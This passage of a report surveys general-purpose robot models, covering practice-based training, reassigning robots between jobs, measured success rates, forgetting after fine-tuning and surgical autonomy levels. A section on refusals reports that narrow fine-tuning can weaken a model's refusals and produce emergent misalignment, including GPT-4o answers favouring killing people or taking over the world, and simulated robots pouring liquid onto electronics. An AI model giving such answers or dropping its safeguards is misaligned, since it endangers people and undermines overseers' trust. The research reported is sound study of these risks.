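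Engineers then retrain the VLA on all the data, adding a text label that marks each movement's advantage as positive or negative. The label is positive if the advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task, and it is always positive for the operator's corrections. When the robot is working, it always receives the positive label, much as π0.7 always receives a quality rating of 5.

For T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues collected 300 attempts on four robots in each of two rounds, without human corrections. The first round raised the success rate above 90 percent, and the two rounds together increased successful folds per hour by half. For box assembly, they collected 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Each round of training took about 200 H100 GPU-hours on average. On espresso and varied laundry, practice more than doubled successful completions per hour and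 roughly halved failures.

The practice also depended on a lot of human labour. People judged the results, made corrections and reset the scene after each attempt. Corrections alone were not enough, because an operator who takes over disrupts the task, some operators are better than others, and corrections do little to improve speed. The robot explores only through random variation in its own movements and through human corrections, so it may never find a better technique that is very different from its own.

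Another risk is that training rewards speed where care matters more. Recap deducts a point for every step and many more for failure, so among the attempts that people mark as successful, it favours the faster ones. This is sensible for T-shirts, but on a hospital ward it would favour a robot that hands over a cup abruptly, unless the people marking the attempts counted a rough handover as a failure.

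What a robot learns this way can be used to train the general model. Physical Intelligence included recordings from π\*0.6's practice in π0.7's training, and π0.7 did about as well as π\*0.6 on the practised tasks without fine-tuning for each one. A supplier could therefore let specialised robots practise separately and later combine their experience in one model.

### From folding laundry to packing orders

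Two of Physical Intelligence's customers use the same base model, π0.6, for different jobs. Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses. In *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (2026), each company describes its own results, which nobody has independently checked. Neither company moved a robot from one job to the other, but the two cases together show what such a move would involve.

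Suppose a laundry sells one of its folding robots to a warehouse. This is roughly what the new owner could keep and what it would need:

| | Reused | New |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Arms, cameras and controllers | Perhaps different grippers, and a packing bench within reach |
| Model | The general model from before laundry training | Parameters fine-tuned for packing |
| Recordings | Laundry data, if the supplier adds it to the general training set | Demonstrations with the warehouse's own goods, bags and machines |
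| Instructions | The way of dividing a job into subtasks | Subtasks such as opening a bag, inserting an item and sealing |
| Success test | Nothing | The right items, undamaged, in a closed parcel with the right label |
| Supervision | The equipment for remote operators | Operators who know packing, and rules for when to take over |

Amin and colleagues start each job from the general model rather than from the parameters trained on laundry. They also return to the general model for every round of practice, because they found that this prevents the model from drifting. The robot's folding experience therefore helps with packing only if the general model has been trained on it.

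That model's training already covers some of the necessary skills. The training data for Physical Intelligence's first model included packing items into envelopes and assembling boxes. The warehouse could begin by giving the robot one instruction at a time and noting which steps fail. The robot might pick up a folded shirt but fail to open a plastic bag because the two sides cling together. Operators would then record demonstrations of the failed steps. They would also record the complete job, because the robot can be holding the shirt awkwardly when it reaches the bag.

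Engineers would also have to connect the robot to the warehouse's order system, because its cameras can show that a shirt is in a bag but not which customer ordered it. The people who mark practice attempts would need the order as well as the recording, because a neatly packed parcel would look like a success on video even if it contained another customer's shirt.

After fine-tuning, the robot would start on real orders with remote operators ready to take over, and their interventions would provide more training data. Ultra says one of its robots packed orders for a full shift at 96.4 percent autonomy. If that figure is a share of working time, as it is in Weave's results, a person controlled the robot for about 17 minutes in eight hours. Both companies' robots did better when Physical Intelligence added the companies' recordings to the general training set than with fine-tuning alone. For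 Weave, this cut missed grasps by 42 percent and halved interventions per load.

Neither company says how many demonstrations it needed, but the box-assembly experiment suggests how much time practice could add. Its two rounds totaled 1,920 attempts of up to ten minutes each, or at most 320 robot-hours. Four robots would finish in ten eight-hour days or less, not counting the demonstrations, the training and the time to reset each attempt. Reassigning a robot in under a day is therefore plausible mainly for jobs that the general model already covers well.

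### Jobs done mainly in words

The same warehouse could use a language model, with no robot body, to answer customers who complain about missing parcels. Engineers give the model instructions, the refund policy and access to software tools that look up orders and issue refunds. The model reads the complaint and writes a request for the order record, which the software retrieves and adds to the model's input. The model then drafts a reply or asks to use another tool. This cycle resembles a VLA's, except that the model reads documents instead of camera images and produces text instead of movements.

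Engineers can reassign this system very quickly. To move it from complaints to customs forms, they replace the documents, tools and instructions, often without altering any parameters. They don't have to build a new gripper or have it practice for weeks. Physical Intelligence similarly says that a developer who needs an app to understand language can use an existing model, while a company that needs a robot still has to build much of the system itself.

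The errors are different too. The model may apply a refund rule the company has withdrawn, cite one that never existed, or refund the wrong order. Engineers can reduce these errors by supplying current documents, requiring the model to cite the passage it used, and limiting what the tools can do without a person's approval.

Putting the model in a humanoid would add little, since software can open an order record faster than a robot can type the order number. A body is useful when the answer depends on something the records don't show, such as whether the parcel is still behind the packing bench.

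## How well general-purpose robots do unfamiliar work

How often a robot succeeds at unfamiliar work depends on whether the place, the robot's body or the task itself is new. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90 percent of the time on tasks from its training data, but 60 to 80 percent of the time when the task, or the combination of task and robot, is new.

### Familiar work in a familiar place

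At ZhaoFeng, where each Kuavo robot loads bearing parts at its own workstation, the success rate is above 98 percent, according to City News Service. It reports that simulation alone brings a model to a score of 30 to 60, and that data from real robots at a training site raise this to around 80. The robots had already practised the task, with the 15,000 or so grasps mentioned earlier, but the workshop was at first new to them, with its oil stains, changing light and badly placed parts. Success rose above 98 percent only with a lot of data from the production line itself.

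If the 98 percent success rate applies to the whole year's 60,000 or so parts, the robots failed up to 1,200 times, or slightly more than once per operating hour. A failure could be a dropped part that the robot picks up again or a jam that a worker has to clear, and the labour saved depends heavily on which is more common.

Siemens (2026) tested a wheeled robot, the HMND 01 from the British company Humanoid, at its electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot picked up plastic crates, carried them and set them down for human workers. It moved 60 crates an hour, ran for more than eight hours and succeeded in more than 90 percent of its autonomous pick-and-place attempts. These are separate measures, so they do not show that the robot did 90 percent of its work unaided through an eight-hour shift. A robot that completes 60 moves an hour with a 90 percent success rate also fails six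 or seven times an hour.

The trial lasted two weeks and used two sizes of crate, according to Siemens' *Humanoids loading crates and robot dogs sniffing out gas leaks* (2026). Humanoid had built a physical replica for testing at its own site, so the robot had practised the job before the trial began.

BMW ran a longer pilot in 2025 at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's earlier humanoid, Figure 02, positioned more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding over ten months, in about 1,250 operating hours. That is about 72 parts an hour. The totals are good evidence that a humanoid can keep up a repetitive job for months, but they don't include how often a person had to step in. The plant also needed some refitting, even though the robot was human-shaped. BMW added safety barriers and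 partitions and improved the 5G coverage.

### Familiar chores in unfamiliar homes

Figure tested a harder case when it released its Helix 2.5 model in September 2026. It took its humanoids to 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where it had collected no data, to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure had fine-tuned the model for each chore on data from other places, but the toys, towels and bedding were new to the model. Figure made no adjustments for individual homes.

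Figure set the standard for success in advance:

- To tidy a living room, the robot had to put all the toys (13 to 15 of them) in a basket, taking at most a minute per toy.
- A folded towel had to have its four corners within about an inch of each other, and the robot had three minutes per towel.
- On a bed, the pillows and both corners of the duvet had to reach the top third, with the cover smooth. The limit was a minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

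Figure's robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 percent, according to Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. It received no credit for a partly finished chore, and any human intervention for safety counted as a failure. These strict rules make Figure's 56 percent easier to interpret than Siemens' 90 percent. Figure's robot is still far from being useful at home, since it would leave nearly half of its chores unfinished or badly done.

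Figure ran the same test on a second model that had not trained on Index, the company's large collection of videos of people doing everyday things. This model succeeded 9 percent of the time (Леви gives 8.3 percent). Both models had the same task data, network design and training settings, and Infobae describes the evaluations as blind, so the comparison is good evidence that Index helped.

However, the second model started from random parameters and learned only from the data for the three chores. Many VLAs, including π0.7 and Figure's previous model, instead start from a vision-language model. Figure's comparison does not show how much better Index is than this more common starting point.

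The result is also relevant to Brooks's argument that robots will not become dexterous by watching video. Figure's one-inch tolerance for towels is within the 1 to 3 cm precision that Brooks's colleague guessed for robots trained on human demonstrations. Helix 2.5 therefore supports using video to train robots for chores that tolerate errors of this size, but it is not evidence about finer tasks such as threading a needle or gripping a bolt.

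Other tests in new places are hard to compare with Figure's because they measure different things. Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that π0.5 succeeded 83 percent of the time on tasks similar to those in its training data, in homes that were not in that data. When the engineers trained it without recordings from stationary robots in many other homes, the rate fell to 57 percent, which suggests that training on recordings from a wide range of places helps a lot.

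Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four new kitchens and two new bedrooms. They gave the robot 14 sequences of three to six instructions and measured the share of instructions it followed. A robot that followed five of six instructions would score 83 percent by this method and zero by Figure's.

### A familiar task on a different robot

Ai and colleagues also tested whether π0.7 could fold shirts on a robot for which it had no folding data. Most of the folding recordings came from a light two-armed robot. They used a pair of UR5e industrial arms for the test, which are longer and much heavier and have less precise grippers. The model had learned other tasks on these arms, such as putting a pouch in a backpack, so only the combination of task and robot was new.

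π0.7 succeeded in 80 percent of its attempts. Success required a full score of six points, three for making three folds within five inches of the intended line and three for the quality of the result. The shirt started flat on the table, which made the task easier than taking one from a tangled pile. Still, the robot did more than repeat the recorded movements. People operating the smaller robot often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but π0.7 gripped it from directly above, which suits the larger arms better.

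For comparison, ten of Physical Intelligence's most experienced teleoperators each made three attempts with the same arms. They averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots, but they had never folded a shirt with this one and had no warm-up. They succeeded 80.6 percent of the time, though that figure must be slightly off, since 24 successes in 30 attempts would be 80 percent and 25 would be 83.3 percent. On average, the operators earned 90.9 percent of the available points and the robot earned 85.6 percent.

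Matching these experts is less impressive than it sounds because they were new to an awkward machine and would probably have improved with practice. People folding shirts with their own hands would also do much better. The result is still useful because a supplier could record demonstrations on a cheap robot that is easy to operate, then use the skill on a heavy industrial arm.

### New tasks

π0.7 can do some short new tasks from a plain instruction. The engineers collected no robot data for pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker or spinning a desk fan, but the robot could do all three. These tasks take only a few movements. Toasting a bagel takes many more, because the robot has to open the oven, put the bagel in, close the door, turn the knob, fetch a plate and serve the toast. Ai and colleagues state that simply asking for a long unfamiliar task of this kind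 would not work, so they coached the robot through each step.

It is also hard to establish that a task is new. The training data are so extensive that they may include a similar movement under a different label, as they did with the two recordings of an air fryer. Ai and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it matters little in practice whether the robot invents a behaviour or recombines old ones.

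The difference does matter to a buyer whose work is unlike anything in the data. In another experiment, the engineers trained one model without the 20 percent of their robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20 percent. The first model did much worse on new short tasks. A hospital should therefore not expect a rate of 60 to 80 percent on tasks such as changing a drip bag from a model that has practised mainly in kitchens and laundries.

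### Who did the measuring

Most of these figures come from companies with an interest in the result. The table compares the conditions behind them.

| Test | Attempts | Standard for success | Human help | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuavo loading parts | Over 60,000 parts loaded | Not defined | Not stated | A market analyst writing for City News Service |
| HMND 01 moving crates | Not stated | Picking up and placing a crate | None in the attempts counted | Siemens and Humanoid |
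| Helix 2.5 doing chores | 420 | The whole chore, within time limits | A safety intervention counted as failure | Figure, reported by Леви and Infobae |
| π0.7 folding shirts on new arms | Not stated for the robot, 30 for people | Six points out of six | None reported | Ai and colleagues |
| π0.7 using kitchen appliances | Not stated | Points for each completed step | Spoken coaching, or a second network trained on it | Ai and colleagues |

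Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that Figure's results have not been independently peer-reviewed. A company can report its own tests honestly and still produce flattering numbers, because it chooses the tasks, arranges the scene and knows what its robot does well. Figure limited this problem by fixing the model and the scoring rules in advance, but it chose the three chores itself.

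In RoboArena, a testing project shared by several university laboratories, evaluators rather than developers choose the tasks and scenes, which makes it difficult for a developer to prepare for the test. The evaluators run two models on the same type of robot without knowing which is which, then record which did better. However, a ranking doesn't show how often a model succeeds, and the better of two models may still fail too often for a buyer's purposes. A hospital, for example, would also need to know how often the best model fails on the hospital's own work.

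### How small errors add up

If every step of a long job must succeed, the steps are independent and the robot never retries, its chance of finishing is

$$P = p^n$$

where $p$ is the chance of success at each step and $n$ is the number of steps. At 98 percent per step, the robot finishes a 17-step job about 71 percent of the time and a 50-step job about 36 percent of the time. To finish 50 steps 95 percent of the time, it would need to succeed at 99.9 percent of individual steps.

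Failures at ZhaoFeng, where the success rate is 98 percent, have milder consequences because each part is a separate job, so a failure usually affects only one part. When a robot is preparing a hospital room, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

By the same calculation, Figure's improvement from 9 to 56 percent could have come from a much smaller improvement in handling each toy. Suppose both models did as well at tidying as they did overall, and each attempt involved 14 toys. A robot that handled each toy correctly 84 percent of the time would finish about 9 percent of its attempts, while one that did so 96 percent of the time would finish about 56 percent.

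The steps in a real job rarely fail independently. Suppose a robot gets every step right in well-lit homes but only 96 percent right in dim ones, and half the homes are dim. Its average is still 98 percent per step, but it finishes 56 percent of 50-step jobs, rather than the 36 percent expected if failures were independent, because the failures are concentrated in the dim homes. In those homes, it finishes only 13 percent of jobs.

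Noticing and correcting errors makes a much larger difference. If the robot notices a share $d$ of its failures and retries each of those once, with the same chance of success as before, its success rate per step becomes

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,d\,p$$

With $p$ at 98 percent, the results are:

| Failures the robot notices | Finishes 17 steps | Finishes 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 36% |
| Half | 84% | 60% |
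| Nine in ten | 96% | 89% |

A robot that notices most of its mistakes can therefore finish long jobs without getting better at its first attempts. In Figure's video of a robot tidying a room, the robot failed to grasp the last object, then tried again from a different angle, according to 凤凰网's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). Changing the angle matters because an identical second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first. Figure's 56 percent presumably includes successful retries, since the rules allowed up to a minute per toy.

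Retrying also takes time. In the same video, the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels even with almost no mistakes, which would leave little time for retries if a customer were in a hurry. Some errors, such as dropping a glass, cannot be undone. Others may go unnoticed because nothing looks wrong, as with the glass of water for the patient awaiting an operation.

A person can watch for errors that the robot doesn't notice. According to Salvador, buyers of 1X's home robot NEO will be able to schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks. This may get more chores done, but the expert's time adds to the cost of each one.

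### How many humanoids there are and what they do

Production is growing quickly despite these limits. China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and expects to make over 100,000 in the full year, according to a ministry official cited by Global Times. City News Service gives lower figures for shipments within China, about 18,000 in 2025 and a forecast of 62,500 for 2026. Production and shipments are different measures, and neither figure measures how many robots are doing useful work. Some of the robots may be meant for companionship rather than work. The ministry is drafting a standard that would limit emotional companionship and stop humanoids from encouraging users to depend on them.

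Humanoids remain a small part of automation. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots of all kinds in 2025, bringing the number in operation to five million, according to International Federation of Robotics figures cited by Salvador.

In factories, humanoids mostly load and unload machines, and carry and sort things. City News Service does not expect them to take over highly technical work in car production, such as welding, painting or assembling wiring, for at least eight years. This is one market analyst's forecast, but it fits the current trials, which also involve simple handling. BMW's robot, for example, positioned metal parts but did not weld them.

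Large orders do not necessarily mean the robots are ready. Jack Technology, a Chinese maker of industrial sewing machines, has ordered 2,000 humanoids adapted for making clothes, according to Siemens. The logistics company GXO has a more cautious plan. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that GXO may deploy up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids over four years, but only if they meet productivity and safety targets in trials that begin in 2027. The trials will cover picking goods, moving crates, packing and sorting.

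## What learning a new job does to old skills and safeguards

GXO wants the same humanoids to pick, pack and sort, so training them for one job must not make them worse at the others. However, a neural network does not store each skill separately, and fine-tuning it for a new job changes parameters that earlier jobs also depend on. Earlier skills can deteriorate badly as a result, which engineers call *catastrophic forgetting*. The same process can weaken a model's safeguards, such as its refusal of dangerous requests.

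### Why new training damages old skills

Suppose the warehouse robot's network had only two parameters, $u$ and $v$. A loss function measures how badly the network does a job, and a loss of zero is perfect. Moving boxes depends on $u$ alone, while ward work depends on both:

$$L_{\text{box}} = (u-2)^2 \qquad L_{\text{ward}} = (u+v-6)^2$$

The robot arrives from the warehouse with $u=2$ and $v=0$, so its box loss is 0 and its ward loss is 16. Fine-tuning on ward data moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the ward loss fastest, which here raises both equally. Training stops at $u=4$ and $v=2$. The ward loss is now 0, but the box loss has risen to 4, because the ward data contained no information about how $u$ affects box handling.

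The values $u=2$ and $v=4$ would have suited both jobs. Engineers could have found them by mixing in box data and minimising $L_{\text{box}} + L_{\text{ward}}$. They could also have frozen $u$, so that only $v could change, or penalised changes to $u$ with a term such as $\lambda(u-2)^2$. Real models are harder to protect because they have billions of parameters, many of which serve several jobs, and there may be no setting that is perfect for every job.

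### How much a real robot forgot

*Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured forgetting on real robot arms. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on five one-armed tasks, one after another, with 500 teleoperated demonstrations of each. They ran the sequence once with only the new task's data and once with *experience replay*, which mixes in some recordings from earlier tasks. Scores run from 0 to 100, with credit for partly finished attempts.

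| Task, in the order learned | Model trained on this task alone | After all five, new data only | After all five, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Hang a cup | 97.5 | 0 | 95 |
| Press a button | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Fold a towel | 52 | 32 | 96 |
| Push a box | 85 | 85 | 95 |

Without replay, the robot averaged about 99 points on the first four tasks when it had just learned them, but 18 after learning the fifth. On five two-armed tasks, the same average fell from about 93 to 25. The experiments used a single random seed, so smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, but falls this large are unlikely to be.

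Even training meant to correct a robot's mistakes can make it forget old skills. In *RECALL* (2026), engineers fine-tuned a VLA on recordings of recoveries from failure in simulated tasks. In one comparison, the best version trained only on those recordings succeeded 56 percent of the time on tasks that the original model already did well, against 96 percent when the engineers mixed in the old data. The version trained only on the recordings also succeeded less than 1 percent of the time on the tasks they were supposed to improve.

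### What the remedies cost

Replay worked best in these experiments and needed little data. Zhu and colleagues kept about 100 old recordings in total and used them in one training batch in five, which lengthened training for each new task from 4,000 steps to 5,000. A tenth as many recordings worked nearly as well. However, when old recordings appeared in only one batch in twenty, scores on earlier tasks fell by 21 points on average. Using them in half the batches protected old skills best but made new ones harder to learn.

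The right amount of old data to replay also depends on the jobs. When the robot alternated between one-armed and two-armed tasks, training on the one-armed tasks suppressed the movements of the idle arm. The engineers had to replay more old data and favour two-armed recordings by two to one. A supplier needs permission to keep recordings for replay, and a hospital may not want the supplier to store video of patients for years.

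Shielding important parameters needs no old recordings during the new training, but it has performed poorly in VLAs. One method, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how much each parameter mattered to earlier jobs and penalises changes to those that mattered most. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested it on ten simulated tasks. The success rate of Physical Intelligence's π0 on earlier tasks fell by 61 percentage points with the penalty and 70 without it. For NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, the drop was 77 points with the penalty and 75 without it. With replay, neither model lost more than half a point.

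Freezing part of a network protects that part completely but also stops it from learning anything from the new job. If engineers freeze the part that interprets images, for example, the robot may struggle with medical equipment that looks unlike anything in its earlier training. A separate LoRA adapter for each job can adjust that part without overwriting it, but the supplier then has to make sure the robot loads the right adapter.

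### Do large models forget less?

Liu and colleagues found that large pretrained models forget less than small ones when both replay some old data. With 2 percent of the old data, π0 and GR00T N1.5 lost about 10 to 20 points on earlier tasks, while small networks trained from scratch lost 40 to 50. With 20 percent, the large models lost almost nothing.

Without replay, the large models forgot most of what they had learned, losing 70 and 75 points. Some of the knowledge survived in a form the robot could not use, since π0 regained its best performance on an old task in 6 to 11 percent of the original training steps. The engineers still needed that task's full dataset to retrain it.

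A low forgetting score can also mean that a model never learned much. When Liu and colleagues trained π0's architecture from scratch with ample replay, it forgot as little as the pretrained version, but its average success rate was 66 percent, compared with 86 percent for the pretrained version.

Reinforcement learning may reduce the need for replay. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) used it to train a 7-billion-parameter VLA on a series of simulated tasks, with LoRA adapters and no old data. On one benchmark, the model lost only 0.3 points on earlier tasks. The loss was 79 points when they used imitation instead, and 41 when they trained all the parameters rather than an adapter. A small network with 12 million parameters ended with an average success rate of only 13 percent.

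The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of movements the robot already tries, while imitation can push it towards movements it would almost never have made. But reinforcement learning takes a lot of practice. The training used about 50,000 simulated attempts, which at one minute each would take a single real robot about five weeks without a break.

The simulated results may also overstate how well old skills survive. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) repeated the π0 experiment with replay and confirmed that the model forgot almost nothing in the original scenes. They then changed details such as the lighting, camera angle and object positions. In three of the four task sets, the model lost 40 to 48 points on earlier tasks in these altered scenes, and its success often fell to nearly zero after it learned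 one or two more tasks. The replayed recordings all came from the original scenes, which may have tied the old skills more closely to them.

Ruiz and colleagues tested one model with one random seed, so other models may do better. Still, a hospital could easily miss the damage if it checked an old skill only in the room where the supplier recorded it.

### Refusals and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change the parameters that a language model's refusals depend on, even when the new data are harmless. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites an experiment by Rim and colleagues in which fine-tuning on harmless data raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.5 percent in one class of models. A supplier that trained a model only to write ward reports could therefore unintentionally weaken its refusals.

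*Emergent misalignment* is a different effect, in which narrow training makes a model behave worse on unrelated subjects. As Schreiber and Goldstein recount, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then sometimes gave answers in favour of killing people or taking over the world when asked about other things, although the training data contained nothing of the kind, while a version trained on secure code did not. It gave such answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions that the experimenters picked afterwards because they showed the behaviour, but 6 percent of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) separates this effect from weakened refusals, since a model can become more likely to help with harmful requests without suggesting harmful ideas unprompted.

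Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one of two training runs. This is mildly reassuring for robots, because the vision-language model inside π0.7 is far smaller. But the subject of the training matters too. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a test by Chua and colleagues in which a 32-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers about 42 percent of the time.

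The effect may also be avoidable. In five of the seven training runs where open models became misaligned, Schreiber and Goldstein could stop training before this happened and keep at least 90 percent of the coding skill. By contrast, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found no strong case in which a model learned the task equally well but stayed better aligned. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little further training quickly reversed the effect, but most of this apparent recovery disappeared when Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for response length.

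Engineers therefore can't rely on a general rule about when fine-tuning is safe. They have to compare the model before and after training, on subjects well outside the new job.

### Have robots lost safeguards this way?

The evidence above comes from models that produce text. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports a related effect in models that also take images as input. These models are closer to VLAs, but the paper does not show the effect in a robot's movements.

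The closest robot experiment is *HazardArena* (2026), in which Chen, Gao and colleagues used pairs of simulated scenes that require the same movement but differ in whether it is safe, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stove. They fine-tuned four VLAs on the safe versions only. As the models improved at the safe tasks, they also carried out more of the dangerous ones. In one pair, π0's success rate rose from 0 to 24 percent at a safe pouring task and from 0 to 18 percent at pouring liquid onto electronics. The same pattern appeared when π0 controlled a real arm.

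This is a serious problem, but the models did not lose a safeguard. They did little harm early in training because they could hardly pour. Adding examples of refusal did not solve the problem, because the models learned superficial cues that failed when the safe and dangerous scenes looked alike. None of these experiments shows a robot that reliably refused dangerous tasks and then stopped refusing them after learning a new job, or a robot with emergent misalignment. Both possibilities are inferences from language models.

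There is better evidence that robot training can damage the knowledge that semantic safety depends on. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports results on POPE, a test in which a vision-language model answers yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture. After training on robot movements alone, one model's score fell from 88.87 percent to 0.04 percent. Guessing would score around 50 percent, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers rather than lost its ability to see. Mixing in an equal amount of general visual data did not prevent the decline. A robot with this damage might still grasp a kettle correctly, but engineers could no longer ask it what it had seen.

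### Habits that carry over

A robot that retains skills from its old job may apply them where they do harm, which can be a greater danger than forgetting them. In a mild example from Sinha and colleagues, a robot picks up a bag of crisps too forcefully and crushes the contents.

Suppose the warehouse robot lifts 10 kg boxes by pressing a palm against each side. Each palm must support half the weight, or 49 newtons. If friction can support 0.4 times the pressing force, each palm must press with at least 123 newtons, and the operators who recorded the demonstrations used 150 to be safe. The network outputs positions rather than forces, so it never receives this figure. The robot squeezes a box by aiming its palms at points inside it. If the controller adds 30 newtons for every centimetre between a palm and its target, the robot has learned to aim 5 cm inside whatever it lifts.

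On the ward, a nurse asks the robot to help a patient sit up. It places a palm on each side of the patient's chest and again aims each palm at a point 5 cm inside the surface. If the chest gives way by 1 cm on each side, each palm presses with 120 newtons, about the weight of 12 kg. That could injure a frail patient, although the movement would look like a successful lift on video.

Replay would not correct this habit, since it preserves the hard squeeze along with the ability to lift boxes. The robot would have to learn from the ward data when to use which grip, so that data would need to include demonstrations of handling people as well as objects. The supplier would also have to measure the grip force.

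A mistake in scaling can have a similar effect. Engineers usually convert movements to a standard range before training, so a value of 1 might mean 20 cm in the warehouse but 5 cm on the ward. A robot that used the warehouse scale with movements learned on the ward would reach four times too far. Zhu and colleagues compared ways of setting the scale, including one that used different scales for training and testing. Their robots did best when the researchers set the scale from the first task and kept it, though this requires a first task with a wide enough range of movement.

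### One shared model or separate modules

A supplier can update one shared model for each new job, or keep a fixed base model and train a separate module, such as a LoRA adapter, for each job. Hu and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulation. Separate modules prevented forgetting, because training one could not alter the others. On one benchmark, they averaged 79.6 percent success on the trained tasks, against 81.2 percent for the shared model. The shared model also improved from 51.5 to 57.1 percent on tasks outside its training, while the separate modules stayed at 51.5 percent because skills learned in one could not carry over to another.

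Modules make it much easier to check that an old job is unchanged. In a shared model, any update could affect any job, so earlier test results for every job are in doubt. When a supplier adds ward work as a module, its engineers can confirm that the base model and the warehouse module are identical to the versions they tested before. They can then concentrate on the new module and on the software that chooses which module to load. An error in that choice could be dangerous, because a robot that loaded the warehouse module on a ward would behave as it did in the warehouse.

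Modules do not necessarily protect safeguards. With an adapter active, the robot may accept requests that the base model would refuse. Schreiber and Goldstein produced emergent misalignment with LoRA adapters, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites cases with rank-1 adapters, the smallest possible. Removing the adapter restores the base model, so the damage is limited to that job, but engineers have to retest the safeguards with each adapter active.

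A shared model is easier to test than separate modules when work crosses between jobs. If a robot delivers a tray and then helps a patient, testers can observe one model throughout. With separate modules, they also have to test the switch between them, including what happens if the robot is still holding the tray.

The advantage of modules also lasts only while the base model stays the same. Each adapter is a set of corrections to a particular base model, so a supplier with adapters for 20 jobs may have to retrain and check all 20 if it replaces the base model.

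## The robot as surgeon

Surgery depends on a body more than the versadroid's other two professions do. Surgeons do many abdominal operations by laparoscopy, working through small cuts with long, thin instruments and a camera called an endoscope. Each instrument passes through a trocar, a short tube in the abdominal wall, and must pivot there to avoid straining the tissue around the cut. Because the instrument pivots, its tip moves right when the surgeon's hand moves left.

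Several recent robot experiments use the same operation, gallbladder removal. The surgeon first clears the tissue around the duct and the artery that lead to the gallbladder until both are clearly visible, which surgeons call the critical view of safety. The surgeon then clips and cuts each tube and separates the gallbladder from the liver.

### What surgery demands besides dexterity

*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) reports that robots made for surgery can place an instrument to within about 1 mm. Errors not much larger than this can ruin a task. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), Yee, Oh and colleagues trained a robot to remove a rabbit's appendix and tested it first in simulation. The robot's success rate at lifting the appendix fell from 81 to 19 percent when they left a timing fault in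 the training recordings, which increased the error in the instruments' recorded depth from 1.4 mm to about 2.7 mm.

The tissue also moves. Breathing shifts the organs and the trocars, and every cut or pull changes the tissue's shape, so a plan made from a scan soon goes out of date. Bleeding can hide the damaged vessel. A surgical robot that cannot see can't just stop and wait for help, as a warehouse robot usually can, because the patient would keep bleeding.

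Anatomy varies too. In *ImitateCholec*, Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026) found unusual arrangements in about 10 percent of the pig gallbladders they examined, such as an artery that branched or crossed the duct. Placing a clip takes much the same movement in these cases, but the surgeon has to work out which tube to put it on. Sometimes the surgeon should change the operation or stop. Before operating on pigs with a robot, Liang and colleagues listed the conditions for switching to conventional surgery: unstable circulation, too poor a view or too little space to continue safely, or a robot fault that prevented them from finishing safely.

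### Levels of autonomy

Researchers describe how much a surgical robot does by itself on a scale from 0 to 5. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* gives the names of the levels, with slight variations elsewhere:

- Level 0 is no autonomy.
- Level 1 is robot assistance. The surgeon controls every movement.
- Level 2 is task autonomy. The robot carries out a specific subtask under supervision.
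- Level 3 is supervised or conditional autonomy. The robot performs an entire task while a surgeon watches and can step in.
- Level 4 is high autonomy. The robot carries out a complete procedure with minimal human intervention.
- Level 5 is full autonomy, with no surgeon involved.

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) uses a scale of this kind to classify the robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared from 2015 to 2023. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, 86 percent of cleared surgical robots are at level 1 and 6 percent are at level 3. The best-known surgical robot, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, is at level 1. It is teleoperated, meaning the surgeon moves its instruments from a console.

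Writers do not apply the scale consistently. *Surgery 4.0* puts laser eye surgery and robotic bone milling at level 4, because the machine carries out a programmed sequence after the surgeon approves the plan. But milling a cavity for an implant is only one step of an operation, so level 3 would fit the definitions above at least as well.

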